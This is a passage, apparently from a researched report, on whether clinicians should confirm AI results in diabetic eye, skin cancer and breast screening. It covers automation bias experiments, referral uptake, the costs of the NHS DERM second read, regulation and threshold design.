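Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, tested how radiologists review marks already made on mammograms. Four radiologists in France re-read mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. For a random half of the cases, the marks came from a model, and for the rest they came from one of five other radiologists. The researchers also chose at random whether to tell the reviewer the source of the marks.

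With each breast counted separately, the reviewers found 20 of the 52 cancers that the first reader had missed and removed 193 of 394 false alarms. But they also dismissed 13 of the 316 cancers that the first reader had correctly marked, and in all 13 cases the first reader was the model. If the model made about half of the 316 correct marks, the reviewers rejected about 8% of its correct marks and none of the radiologists'.

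Prejudice against AI can't fully explain this, because the reviewers knew the marks came from a model in only seven of the 13 cases. Most of these cancers were small or subtle. Sossavi and colleagues suggest that false alarms may also have overloaded the reviewers, and that badly sized boxes around the tumours may not have drawn their attention.

A clinician who sees many false flags has good reason to doubt the next one. In the hypothetical eye service, three-quarters of flagged patients are healthy, and at 1% prevalence 94% would be. A reviewer who dismissed every flag there would usually be right but would miss every patient with the disease. This could help explain why one Navarre GP rejected three in four of the model's proposed referrals.

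The French results are consistent with this explanation, because the model raised more false alarms than the radiologists did. But its correct flags may also have been harder to recognise. A better test would show reviewers the same correct flags mixed with different numbers of false ones.

Sossavi and colleagues cite a Swedish trial in real screening, in which radiologists met to discuss women whom a model or a radiologist had flagged. The groups gave less weight to the model's flags than to their colleagues'.

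Doctors can also reject good advice for trivial reasons. In Groh and colleagues' experiment, half the doctors saw the button for adopting the suggestion as their main diagnosis at the top of the list, and half saw it at the bottom. With the button at the bottom, doctors chose it nine percentage points less often, and their final leading diagnosis was less accurate, by 12 points among dermatologists and seven points among primary care doctors.

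### Does it matter who answers first?

Anchoring is the tendency for the first answer a person sees to pull their judgement towards it. A reviewer who sees "no disease" before opening the photograph may look for reasons to agree.

Xu and colleagues tested this by showing some participants the model's advice from the start and others only after they had given their own answer. They report that wrong advice did more harm when it came first, for both doctors and the public. When it came first with a written explanation, the share of deferential doctors rose by 19 percentage points, although that measure has the weakness described above. Across all images, the order made no measurable difference to final accuracy.

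*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead researcher's department, Columbia DBMI, concludes that doctors' ability to catch AI errors depends on thinking for themselves first. But answering first doesn't fully protect them. Participants in Tschandl and colleagues' study had already made a diagnosis when they saw the altered probabilities, and the wrong advice still made them less accurate.

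Clinicians may rarely change an answer they have already given. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), ten trainee radiologists made 2,230 readings of single breasts and then saw a model's output. They changed their rating in 9.7% of readings. Every trainee answered before seeing the output, so the study can't show whether they would have followed the model more often if they had seen its output first.

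### How do rare disease and fear of blame affect reviewers?

When disease is rare, reviewers may expect to find nothing and look less carefully. In the invented service, a reviewer could accept every all-clear without looking and be right 99.5% of the time, so their daily work would give them little reason to keep searching.

Most of the experiments in this section can't measure this effect, because the researchers included far more disease than a screening service would see. Sossavi and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made their reviewers more alert than usual, and warn against expecting the same correction rates in routine screening. Paola Clauser, a radiologist whose editorial Hall quotes, has a related concern that clinicians used to a model performing well might not notice when a software update makes it worse.

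Fear of blame should make reviewers more likely to refer, since they may be blamed for a missed cancer if they cancel a referral, while referring a healthy person causes inconvenience. This fits the high overturn rate among the NHS dermatologists, whom the evaluators called risk averse. It doesn't fit the Navarre GPs, who cancelled about half of the proposed referrals, although those patients would have new photographs a year later.

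Clinicians also lean towards caution when they can't be blamed for a mistake. The trainee radiologists, who were reading old cases, raised their suspicion after seeing the model's output more often than they lowered it. In Groh and colleagues' online experiment, primary care doctors were 4.4 percentage points more likely to ask for a dermatologist's opinion on dark skin than on light skin, and they found dark skin harder to diagnose. Uncertainty may therefore explain some referrals that look defensive.

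### Can clinicians learn when the model is wrong?

Clinicians could correct both kinds of mistake if they knew about them, but in screening they often don't find out. Disease that both the model and the reviewer miss may be found a year or more later, at another clinic. A reviewer who wrongly cancels a referral may never learn of the mistake.

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, found that even immediate feedback may not be enough. In their first experiment, 105 doctors treated 60 imaginary patients with an imaginary drug. An AI system had supposedly labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. After each decision, the doctor learned whether that patient had recovered.

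The doctors gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. At the end, they rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, but their average ratings were 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others.

The doctors' decisions probably helped hide the error. Because they treated fewer of the patients labelled less sensitive, fewer of those patients recovered. At the average treatment rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" group would get better, compared with 48% of the others, so the labels would seem correct. To find the error, a doctor would have to compare recovery among only the treated patients in each group.

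In a second experiment, with 118 different doctors, the drug did nothing. Patients had a 70% chance of recovery whether they took it or not. The doctors still gave it to the "highly sensitive" patients about twice as often as to the others, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 47.2 for the others, when the correct rating was 0.

A screening service can create the same kind of illusion. If only flagged patients have a full examination, nearly all the disease clinicians find will be in flagged patients, however many cases the model has missed. But the comparison is limited because a grader can see independent evidence in a photograph that the model might be wrong. Vinas and colleagues' doctors had no images or medical histories to check the label against, and nobody told them whether the system had been tested.

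Feedback may work better when it is about a single, visible mistake. Groh and colleagues told doctors the correct diagnosis after every image. This may be one reason wrong suggestions did so little harm in their experiment, but they did not test a version without feedback.

### Is this really a bias towards machines?

Researchers disagree about whether "automation bias" is the right name for these results. The dispute has focused on a randomised trial in Pakistan by Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The trial's 44 doctors, who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI, diagnosed six written cases in 2025. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

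Doctors who received only correct AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received some wrong ones, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Qazi and colleagues conclude that the wrong recommendations caused automation bias, even in doctors trained to evaluate AI critically.

Critics argue that the trial shows only the ordinary effect of bad information. A wrong laboratory report or a mistaken colleague would also lower a doctor's score. To show a special bias towards machines, researchers would have to give some doctors the same errors from a human source. The trial also had no group without recommendations, so part of the gap may exist because correct advice raised the other doctors' scores.

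Taib and colleagues addressed the second criticism in their mammography experiment by comparing readers with their own unaided performance. Seeing the model's result was associated with worse performance than seeing no result. But they did not test whether a colleague's wrong opinion would have lowered performance as much.

Sossavi and colleagues found that reviewers were about twice as likely to correct a wrong opinion from an AI model as one from a radiologist, mainly because they rejected more of the model's false alarms. Telling reviewers whether the first reader was a person or a model raised the share of errors they corrected from 13.6% to 19.1%. These radiologists did not defer more to the model than to another radiologist. But they knew how accurate the model was, and one of the study's authors works for the model's manufacturer.

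Vinas and colleagues' results also suggest that the effect may not depend on AI. They had previously run similar experiments with members of the public, without describing the labels as the work of AI, and found the same pattern. However, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites research on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong AI advice even after learning that the system was unreliable, which ordinary trust in a good source can't explain.

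#### When is it reasonable to trust the model?

Some reliance on a model is sensible. In the invented eye service, the model clears 8% of people with the disease and 85% of people without it. An all-clear therefore multiplies the odds of disease by 0.08 ÷ 0.85, or about 0.09. A grader who sees an ambiguous spot and puts the chance of disease at 30% should lower that to about 4% after learning that the model cleared the image. This assumes that the model and the grader make independent errors. If they tend to make errors on the same images, the all-clear is weaker evidence and the chance is higher than 4%.

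A grader who reasons this way will be right more often overall but is also more likely to miss the patients the model misses. An experiment that includes many of the model's misses can therefore make reasonable trust look like carelessness. In Taib and colleagues' test set, 70% of the mammograms that the model cleared showed cancer, compared with 67% of all the mammograms. An all-clear in that set was no evidence against cancer, but readers who expected the model to perform as it would in ordinary screening had no reason to suspect this.

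The 2026 follow-up to the Pakistani trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, keeps the term "automation bias" and defines it as uncritical acceptance. It describes the aim as "trust calibration", or matching scrutiny to the accuracy of the advice. By that standard, following a wrong result is not always poor judgement.

A second reader's job is to give the screening service an opinion independent of the model's, which is narrower than making the best overall guess. If the reader becomes less suspicious because the model has cleared the image, the model's opinion counts twice, and the second read becomes less likely to find the patients the model missed.

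## What does confirmation cost, and when is it removed?

A clinician's check takes time and money even when it corrects no errors. In diabetic eye screening, patients who wait days for a person to read their photographs seem less likely to go on to see a specialist. In the NHS skin service, the company's second read adds £17 per case, and hospitals may drop it for most patients once staff are confident in using the model. Medical device rules in the US, the EU and the UK do not require a clinician to confirm every result.

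### How many patients does the wait lose?

At Stanford, patients whose photographs the model graded got a result within 48 hours, while a specialist's reading took up to seven days. *Artificial Intelligence Improves Patient Follow-Up in a Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Program* (2023) reports that 35.5% of the 279 patients the model flagged went to the university's eye clinic within 90 days. The rate was 12.0% among the 117 patients referred under human reading and 11.7% among the 103 referred under a "hybrid" of model and specialist.

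The specialists in the hybrid group read photographs that the model could not grade. They did not confirm its flags, so the hybrid figure does not measure the downside of confirmation. Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues (2026) report in *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* that the group's referrals included patients whose images remained ungradable. An unreadable photograph may be a weaker reason to make an appointment than signs of disease.

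The 35.5% also leaves out patients who saw an eye doctor outside the university clinic. With those visits included, follow-up in the model group was 69.2%, but the comparison between the three groups covers only the university clinic. About 70% of surveyed patients who had followed up said they chose a clinic because of their primary care referral. A change in where doctors referred patients could therefore have raised the university clinic's share without more patients seeing a specialist.

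Timing is another problem, because the human-reading period began in September 2019 and lasted 18 months, which included the first year of the pandemic. This can't explain the low figure in the hybrid group, because the clinics were already using the model by then. Bhavsar, Minerd and Piri (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, add that some patients came from endocrinology clinics, which may refer people to an eye doctor whatever the screening shows. They also note that some patients said they didn't attend because of gaps in their knowledge, which a faster result alone would not fix.

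A randomised trial in Rwanda by Leigh and colleagues isolates the effect of the wait much better. The model decided who needed a referral in both groups. One group of 136 patients got their results immediately, while the other 139 patients got theirs three to five days later, after a person had graded the images. In the first group 51.5% attended their referral, compared with 39.6% in the second. The difference was barely statistically significant.

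Leigh and colleagues rate this trial at low risk of bias, but Rahmati, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, criticise it for a dropout rate of 60.4%. The criticism may be a mistake, because 60.4% is the share of the delayed group who did not attend, and attendance is the outcome the trial set out to measure.

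#### The wait compared with wrong dismissals

The Rwandan rates can be applied to the invented eye service from earlier, where the model correctly flags 460 patients and the clinician confirms 414 of them.

| | Patients with disease who reach a specialist | Healthy people who reach a specialist |
|---|---|---|
| No confirmation, immediate result | 237 | 734 |
| Confirmation during the visit | 213 | 73 |
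| Confirmation some days later | 164 | 56 |

In this example, 24 patients miss their appointment because the clinician wrongly dismisses them, and another 49 miss it because of the wait, but the specialists see far fewer healthy people. The calculation assumes that people with and without the disease are equally likely to attend, and a wait may affect attendance differently in other countries.

#### Evidence from other countries

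Leigh and colleagues combined six studies and found that patients were 1.89 times as likely to complete a referral after AI screening as under the existing service. The true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.18 to 3.03, and they rate the evidence as low certainty. In two of the studies, the comparison patients had not been screened at all, because their clinics simply referred everyone with diabetes. Those studies can't show what a human reading costs. The other four compared the model with human graders:

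| Study | Attended after model's result | Attended after human reading | Other differences between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda | 51.5% | 39.6% | None reported |
| China | 77.8% | 58.4% | Model group also got treatment advice |
| Thailand | 89.1% | 70.9% or 77.3% | Model group also got text reminders |
| Stanford | 35.5% | 12.0% | Groups came from different periods |

The review gives two figures for the Thai comparison group. The gain is 18 percentage points with the lower figure and 12 with the higher one, and the 12-point gain could be due to chance. Outcomes were better with faster results in all four studies and in the Tanzanian trial described earlier, but the Rwandan study is the only one in the table without an obvious alternative explanation.

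Rahmati and colleagues also found 1.89, but their figure is an odds ratio, a different measure. 87% of their patients came from a Johns Hopkins study of whether people had their annual eye test, not whether they completed a referral.

Patients wait for a result because most services send the photographs to someone who reads them later, not because a person checks them. Leigh and colleagues point out that a grader could also give a result during the visit, in person or over a live link.

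Waiting for confirmation probably matters less in the NHS skin service, because the second read takes at most two days of a 28-day pathway and most of the patients it covers need no appointment.

### What does the check cost in work and money?

In Navarre, GPs read the photographs of all 22,962 patients screened after the model's introduction, and ophthalmologists read those of the 15% whom the GPs referred, for a total of about 26,300 readings. The developers calculate in *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* that without the GPs, the total would have been 4.27 times smaller, or about 6,200.

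This figure gives equal weight to GP and ophthalmologist readings, although ophthalmologists are scarcer. Removing the GPs would have saved the hospital about 23,000 GP readings but added about 2,800 ophthalmologist readings. That would reduce the cost of reading unless an ophthalmologist's reading cost more than about eight times as much as a GP's. The estimate also leaves out the extra eye examinations that more referrals would lead to.

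A service that used AI to screen for several retinal diseases would save specialists less reading than one that screened only for diabetic retinopathy. In the Korean study, *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases*, specialists would have had to read less than 8% of images for diabetic retinopathy, about 12% for blocked retinal veins and 13.5% to 16.8% for age-related macular degeneration.

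#### The price of a second read

NICE lists DERM's price as £30 per referral, plus £8.20 if NHS staff review the case remotely. A second read by the company's own dermatologist costs another £17. A case that DERM labels benign therefore costs £30 without the second read and £47 with it.

The manufacturer estimates that a trust with 10,000 urgent referrals would save about £60,000 by using DERM autonomously instead of with a second read (Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care*). The trust would also save about 900 appointments' worth of dermatologists' time, mainly because second readers send many healthy patients to the hospital.

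At £17 each, £60,000 pays for about 3,500 second reads. These would catch about 12 cancers at the rate seen in the government-commissioned evaluation, or about 45 at the higher rate from Greater Manchester. Each cancer found would cost £1,300 to £5,100 in reading fees and take as much dermatologist time as 20 to 75 appointments. The cost would be even higher if the second read found as little as it did under version B of DERM in Birmingham and West Suffolk. Most of the cancers would probably be slow-growing basal cell carcinomas, but finding a single early melanoma could justify a much higher price.

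#### Does removing it save the NHS money?

NIHR ARC KSS compared several services with the traditional one, in which every patient sees a dermatologist in person.

| Service | Estimated return for every £1 spent |
|---|---|
| Remote dermatology without DERM | £2.50 |
| DERM in hospitals, with second read | £1.70 |
| DERM in hospitals, without second read | £2.00 |
| DERM in the community, with second read | £1.10 |
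| DERM in the community, without second read | £1.00 |

Removing the second read improves the return in hospitals, but dermatologists reading photographs without DERM still appear to offer better value. That comparison may understate DERM's value, because the evaluators' figures for ordinary remote dermatology came largely from the best-performing sites. DERM also cut the time spent reviewing images by 42%, which matters where a hospital cannot hire more dermatologists. The community figures come from only 537 patients.

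A second analysis, which included patients' health, found that removing the second read slightly reduced costs and slightly improved health at all four sites. The health gain is surprising, since removing the second read can only increase the number of missed cancers. The evaluators had little data on the harm from missed cancers and describe the analysis as broadly inconclusive.

Other estimates are no firmer. In an overview for NHS England, Edge Health estimates that autonomous use could save up to £86 per case, based on a model it calls illustrative. The manufacturer's model suggests autonomous DERM could be good value compared with in-person appointments. NICE is less sure that it would be better value than remote dermatology, because estimates of how often dermatologists correctly clear harmless lesions from photographs range from 35% to 84%. Walton and colleagues think the company's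 modelling may rest on optimistic assumptions, and found no published study of DERM's cost-effectiveness.

### How do NHS hospitals come to drop the second read?

NICE's advisory committee initially recommended more research before the NHS adopted DERM. After formal challenges to the draft guidance, a panel ruled that the committee had not followed NICE's framework for new technologies. The panel said that under that framework, the committee would have recommended DERM while the company collected more evidence. NICE changed the recommendation accordingly and published it in May 2025.

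The guidance allows hospitals to use DERM for three years, with or without a second read. Hospitals should monitor its accuracy and have a professional check the results for people with black or brown skin. For everyone else, this check is one of several precautions a hospital can take "when necessary". The company must confirm each year that it is collecting the evidence NICE wants.

NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* advises hospitals to consider starting with a second read. They can move to autonomous use "once there is local confidence in implementation practices", but the advice does not specify a number of cases or a maximum rate of missed cancers. Skin Analytics describes the initial period as a chance for staff to learn to take good photographs and recognise which lesions DERM can't assess.

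A single hospital could hardly use this period to measure how many cancers DERM misses. An average trust in the government evaluation had 4,320 urgent referrals a year. If about 35% had a second read, as the company's cost estimate implies, and the second reader found one missed cancer in every 300 cases, the trust would find about five a year. The chance of finding none in the first three months would be more than one in four, so a hospital that found none would learn very little about the model's safety.

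#### What happened at hospitals that dropped it?

Slides by the manufacturer's commercial director give results from two hospital trusts that moved to autonomous use (Dovey, in *Evidence-Based Evolution*).

| Share of patients discharged | With second read | Autonomous use |
|---|---|---|
| Chelsea and Westminster | 48% | 58% |
| West Suffolk | 11% | 22% |

Chelsea and Westminster had discharged 31% of patients when dermatologists read photographs without DERM. The increases in its discharge rate after the hospital dropped the second read fit the company's estimate of 900 appointments saved per 10,000 referrals. But a higher rate is an improvement only if the extra patients discharged did not need to be seen, and the slides do not include how many later turned out to have cancer.

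*Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, a more recent company poster by McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues, reports DERM's accuracy in routine use. The negative predictive value was 99.5% for all skin cancers and 99.9% for melanoma, so about one in 200 lesions DERM cleared was a cancer and about one in 1,000 was a melanoma. McLauchlan and colleagues project that autonomous use could safely prevent nearly nine in ten assessments of lesions that doctors consider benign. This is a forecast from monitoring data, so it can't replace following up patients discharged without a second read.

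#### Black and brown skin

NHS England wants the second read to continue for people with black or brown skin throughout the three years. It says DERM appears to perform similarly in these patients and others, but there have been too few cases to be sure. Software from the manufacturer, Skin Analytics, can automatically send these patients' benign results to a clinician. The company says this affects 2–4% of patients, so the second reads would cost at most about £7,000 per 10,000 referrals. It also stresses that the guidance is advisory and hospitals can decide for themselves.

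A second reader may be less likely to catch DERM's mistakes in people from Black and Asian ethnic groups, for whom NICE most wants the check. The company told NICE that health professionals assess skin lesions less accurately in these groups, and Groh and colleagues found a similar gap for skin disease in general.

### What can autonomous eye devices in the US decide?

The US Food and Drug Administration authorised two autonomous eye devices, IDx-DR in 2018 and EyeArt in 2020. In *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, Hanhart, Celi and colleagues (2026) explain that both devices determine only whether a patient needs to see an eye specialist, who makes the diagnosis.

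| Main trial | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | 87.2% | 90.7% |
| EyeArt | 96% | 88% |

According to the Navarre developers, the IDx-DR trial's researchers discussed minimum targets of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity with the FDA before the trial. A device that just met the sensitivity target would miss about one in seven patients with referable disease. DERM's 95% target is stricter, which makes sense because the NHS skin pathway has no later screening round to catch a missed case.

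The American devices are also often used on patients who would otherwise not be screened, rather than in place of a human reader. In a trial of young people with diabetes, everyone in the AI group completed an eye examination at their diabetes appointment, while 22% of those whom doctors referred in the usual way completed one (*The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases*). A device that misses one case in eight can therefore find more disease than referral to a specialist does when most patients never go.

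One American clinic had people re-read the photographs after IDx-DR had graded them. The device had flagged 138 of 965 patients with readable images, and the readers judged that about 38 of these needed an eye examination (American Academy of Ophthalmology's *Reliable AI System for DR Screening*). They found no such patients among the 827 it had cleared. By their standard, checking only the flagged cases would have saved about 100 people an unnecessary examination without missing anyone who needed one. With only about 38 patients to detect, though, the device's true sensitivity could be as low as 91%.

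False alarms are the main drawback of leaving out the clinician in this setting. Hanhart and colleagues report that, at typical rates of disease, only 12% to 51% of flagged patients have referable retinopathy. Cameras that work without dilating the pupils also produce ungradable images in 12% to 43% of cases. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* cautions that regulatory clearance does not guarantee that a device is ready for routine use.

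#### Who is liable for a missed case?

IDx-DR's manufacturer contractually accepts liability for diagnostic errors. Hanhart and colleagues call this exceptional, because most companies selling medical AI leave liability with the doctor. If an autonomous device misses eye disease in a patient who then loses their sight, the dispute could involve the primary care doctor who used it, the company that built it and the specialist who never saw the patient. Hanhart and colleagues consider it unresolved who would be liable.

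A confirmation step can make it clearer who is to blame for a missed case without making the blame fairer. Once a clinician has signed off a result, a miss looks like the clinician's error, even if they had little time to review the result and no say in choosing the software. Hanhart and colleagues call professionals in this position "liability sinks". A company or hospital may therefore have a legal reason to keep the clinician's check even if it catches few errors.

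### What do the rules say about human oversight?

British and European rules put the same software in a higher risk class if it works without a clinician. Dovey gives the classes for skin cancer software:

| Approval mark | Clinician makes the decision | Autonomous use |
|---|---|---|
| UKCA (Britain) | Class I | Class IIa |
| CE (EU) | Class IIa | Class III |

Class III is the EU's highest risk class and also includes pacemakers. Autonomous skin software needs both marks in the last column before NHS hospitals can use it, according to the Edge Health report for NHS England. EU law lets a hospital build software for its own patients, as Navarre's did, if no equivalent product is on sale, but the hospital still needs authorisation.

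The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a specific duty of human oversight for high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need approval from an outside body. Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, to a degree that suits the risk and the system's autonomy. Those people should be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop the system. The article does not require a clinician to review each medical result. As passed, the Act applies these duties to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as August 2028.

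EU and UK data protection law also restricts significant decisions about people that software makes without human involvement, with exceptions that include explicit consent. NHS England separately advises hospitals to obtain informed consent before DERM analyses a patient's photographs.

In the US, the FDA decides for each device whether it may give results without a clinician. A 2016 law exempts some decision-support software from FDA regulation if a professional can check the basis for its advice, but the exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images. Adding a confirmation step therefore does not free a retinal or skin model from FDA review. In 2021, the FDA and its British and Canadian counterparts published non-binding principles for medical AI. Under one of them, developers should test the clinician and the model as a team when they work together.

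### Should the NHS keep the second read?

In the government evaluation, 85% of patients rated the service good or very good, and 13% were uncomfortable with AI helping to determine their diagnosis. But NIHR ARC KSS found that the second read reassured patients and staff, and that some staff opposed removing it at this stage. Walton and colleagues found "very substantial resistance", particularly among clinicians, to using DERM without a dermatologist. Other clinicians told evaluators they would accept removing the second read if there were enough evidence.

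Some of the objections to removing the professional's check concern safety. NICE's assessors estimated that if DERM alone detects 95% of cancers, adding the check could raise this to about 98%, which would mean it catches three in five of the cancers DERM misses. Earnshaw and colleagues also have doubts about removing the check because of missed cancers.

Others concern patients who do not have cancer. DERM recognises only some harmless skin conditions, whereas a dermatologist could identify others and suggest treatment. A patient with a painful rash might leave the urgent pathway with no diagnosis and then wait for a routine appointment. The lay members of NICE's committee also worried that people who did not trust a machine's all-clear would go back to their GP. In both cases, the service would have postponed the work or moved it elsewhere instead of reducing it.

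The argument for removing confirmation is that waiting also harms patients. In 2023/24, about 120,000 of more than 650,000 people on the urgent skin cancer pathway waited more than 28 days for a diagnosis or all-clear. The NHS in England had 659 consultant dermatologists and 159 full-time vacancies, according to a 2021 national report. NIHR ARC KSS warns that using DERM nationally with a second read would also need dermatologists. The manufacturer says that a third of high-risk skin cancers are wrongly placed on routine waiting lists, where patients may wait up to a year.

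Removing the second read could lead to more cancers being found early if hospitals gave the time they saved to those patients. By the company's estimate, a trust with 10,000 urgent referrals would gain about 900 appointments. At the yield in the government evaluation, it would also miss about 12 cancers that the second read would have caught. The trust would break even if one in 75 of the extra appointments found a cancer that would otherwise have waited, or one in 20 at the Greater Manchester yield. These figures count a basal cell carcinoma and a melanoma equally, so the balance also depends on which types of cancer are missed and which are found earlier.

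Nobody has shown that hospitals use the time this way. NICE found it unclear whether DERM frees up dermatologists at all, since many patients who leave the urgent pathway may move to the routine one. NICE has asked for data on both pathways before it reviews the recommendation in 2028.

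## How can a confirmation step be designed and checked to catch more errors?

A confirmation step can catch more errors if it depends less on the model's judgement and on the picture the model has already read. In a Hong Kong trial, adding a different kind of scan spared most healthy patients a referral without missing anyone who had the disease. Changing who reads the same picture, and in what order, has brought smaller and less certain gains. Much of the evidence on readers comes from breast screening, where researchers have tested models alongside pairs of human readers on a large scale.

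### Setting the threshold on local patients

The threshold determines which errors reach the clinician, and the manufacturer's setting may not suit a particular clinic. *Customizing AI-based screening with real-world data* (Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues, 2025) tested different thresholds for RetCAD at a German diabetes centre. RetCAD scores each eye from 0 (no retinopathy) to 5 (proliferative disease), and its manufacturer treats scores above 2 as referable.

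| Refer if the score is above | Sensitivity | Specificity | Patients referred, of 1,716 | Severe cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (manufacturer's threshold) | 70.4% | 93.9% | 369 | 13 |
| 1.02 (best balance of sensitivity and specificity) | 86.9% | 82.7% | 564 | 8 |
| 0.1 (researchers' choice) | 93.6% | 69.1% | 766 | 2 |

Using the lowest threshold instead of the manufacturer's found about 62 more patients with referable disease and raised about 335 more false alarms. The sensitivities cover only patients with photographs. Across all 1,716 patients, the reported sensitivity at the lowest threshold was 79.9%, but the researchers counted people without photographs as undetected, even though the service would refer them.

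The researchers chose the thresholds and measured the results on the same patients, so the new thresholds may work less well on other patients. Two-thirds of all eyes scored between 0 and 0.1, so if a new camera raised scores slightly, the lowest threshold could flag many more healthy people. IDx-DR, the other system in the study, reports only a category, so a clinic can't adjust its threshold.

A threshold set elsewhere may detect less disease than intended. Baek and colleagues tested a model whose threshold was meant to detect 99% of disease, but it detected only 93.1% of diabetic retinopathy in their hospital's images. They suggest that differences in patients and cameras, along with a strict reference standard, explain the shortfall.

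*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite problem, a model that flagged too many women. The researchers set a Google model's threshold using mammograms from 2016. When they ran it at two London services in 2023, it flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of women, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers noticed within about two weeks and raised the threshold, which cut the model's rates to 6.7% and 10.0%. A service can spot excess flags this quickly because it doesn't need to know who has cancer, but missed disease takes much longer to detect.

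### Sending uncertain cases to a clinician

A service can send clinicians the cases the model is least certain about, whether it flagged or cleared them. Unlike a review of flagged cases alone, this gives clinicians a chance to find some of the model's misses.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues (2026) used more than 242,000 retinal photographs to measure what share of cases a service could leave to the model if no more than 5% of those results were wrong. The best method could leave 60.8% of glaucoma cases and 57.3% of macular degeneration cases to the model, but only 6.0% of diabetic retinopathy cases. Clinicians would therefore have had to read at least 94% of the diabetic retinopathy images.

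The researchers trained only the final layer of each model for these tasks, so a stronger commercial model could probably handle more cases alone. More elaborate measures of uncertainty did not reliably help. In all nine comparisons, disagreement among five versions of a model predicted its errors less well than the model's own confidence score.

Jebeli and colleagues also tested conformal prediction, which uses local images with known answers to decide when a model should give more than one possible answer. If the model gives both "disease" and "no disease", a clinician needs to look at the image. The target was to include the right answer 90% of the time, and the method did so 86% to 95% of the time. These figures are averages over all patients, so the rate could be lower for a particular group. The researchers did not systematically measure how often the method gave both answers, which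 would determine the clinicians' workload.

A second model can help catch some errors that the first model's confidence scores miss. In *RetinaGuard*, Sulman, Saeed and colleagues (2026) simulated sending 20% of 640 retinal photographs to a specialist. The main model had made 280 unsafe decisions, in which it gave the wrong overall verdict or missed at least one disease. Sending the cases where it was least confident caught 88 of these, and also considering whether a second model disagreed, along with other signals, raised the number to 119. The second model added almost nothing when the main model was stronger.

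Even the better method left 161 unsafe decisions unreviewed. Referring uncertain cases can't catch errors the model makes with high confidence, so a service would still need to check some high-confidence all-clear results.

### Reading before seeing the model's answer

Baek and colleagues recommend that readers record their own judgement before seeing the model's result, and see that result only if the two disagree. If readers can then change their minds, the service should keep their first and final answers so it can measure whether seeing the model's result corrected more errors than it caused.

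Hiding the model's result may not be enough if the reviewer can guess it. When clinicians review only flagged cases, they know that the model suspected disease in every one. The NHS skin service's second readers likewise know that DERM called every lesion they review benign.

A service could mix flagged and cleared cases without labels, so that the reviewer has to judge each one without knowing the model's result. In the invented eye service, the flagged cases plus a random 10% of the cleared ones would make a list of 2,697 patients, 30% of whom the model had cleared.

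Clinicians don't always make better decisions when they answer before seeing the AI's opinion. In a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues (2026), *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians diagnosed cases with help from a language model. They scored 85% when they saw the model's opinion first and 82% when they saw it second, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw it first scored 8.9 percentage points higher.

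The model alone scored 87% and clinicians without it scored 75%, so following its advice usually helped. But clinicians' average score could rise even if they caught fewer of the model's errors, and catching those errors is a second reader's job in screening.

### Warnings and confidence signals

Other attempts to prevent over-reliance have had mixed results. In the Pakistani trial described earlier, doctors did worse when some of the model's advice was wrong, despite 20 hours of training in using AI. Cognitive forcing, a technique for making people stop and reconsider a diagnosis, did not reduce medical students' errors in a 2014 trial cited by Amoei and colleagues. But Sossavi and colleagues' radiologists corrected more errors when they were told whether a model or a person had read the mammogram first.

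The Pakistani researchers then tested warnings in a second randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two doctors assessed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's advice, which contained deliberate, serious errors in three cases. Half the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, and an accuracy rating and coloured traffic light for each case. Each rating was an average from three other language models.

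Doctors who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning, although the true gain could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points. They saw both kinds of warning, so the trial can't show which one helped.

The result may not transfer well to screening photographs. Half of ChatGPT's recommendations were wrong, but only about one in 200 all-clears is wrong in the invented eye service. Most warnings about those all-clears would probably be false, and graders might learn to ignore them. The doctors were also reasoning about written cases, while graders often have to notice a tiny mark in an image.

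The traffic light also depends on other models detecting the error. In Cino and colleagues' experiment, five networks all misdiagnosed the same 823 skin images. A traffic light based on such models could turn green for a missed cancer and make the clinician even less likely to question the result. A service would need to test the traffic light on images its main model misses before showing it to clinicians.

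### Sending disagreements to a third reader

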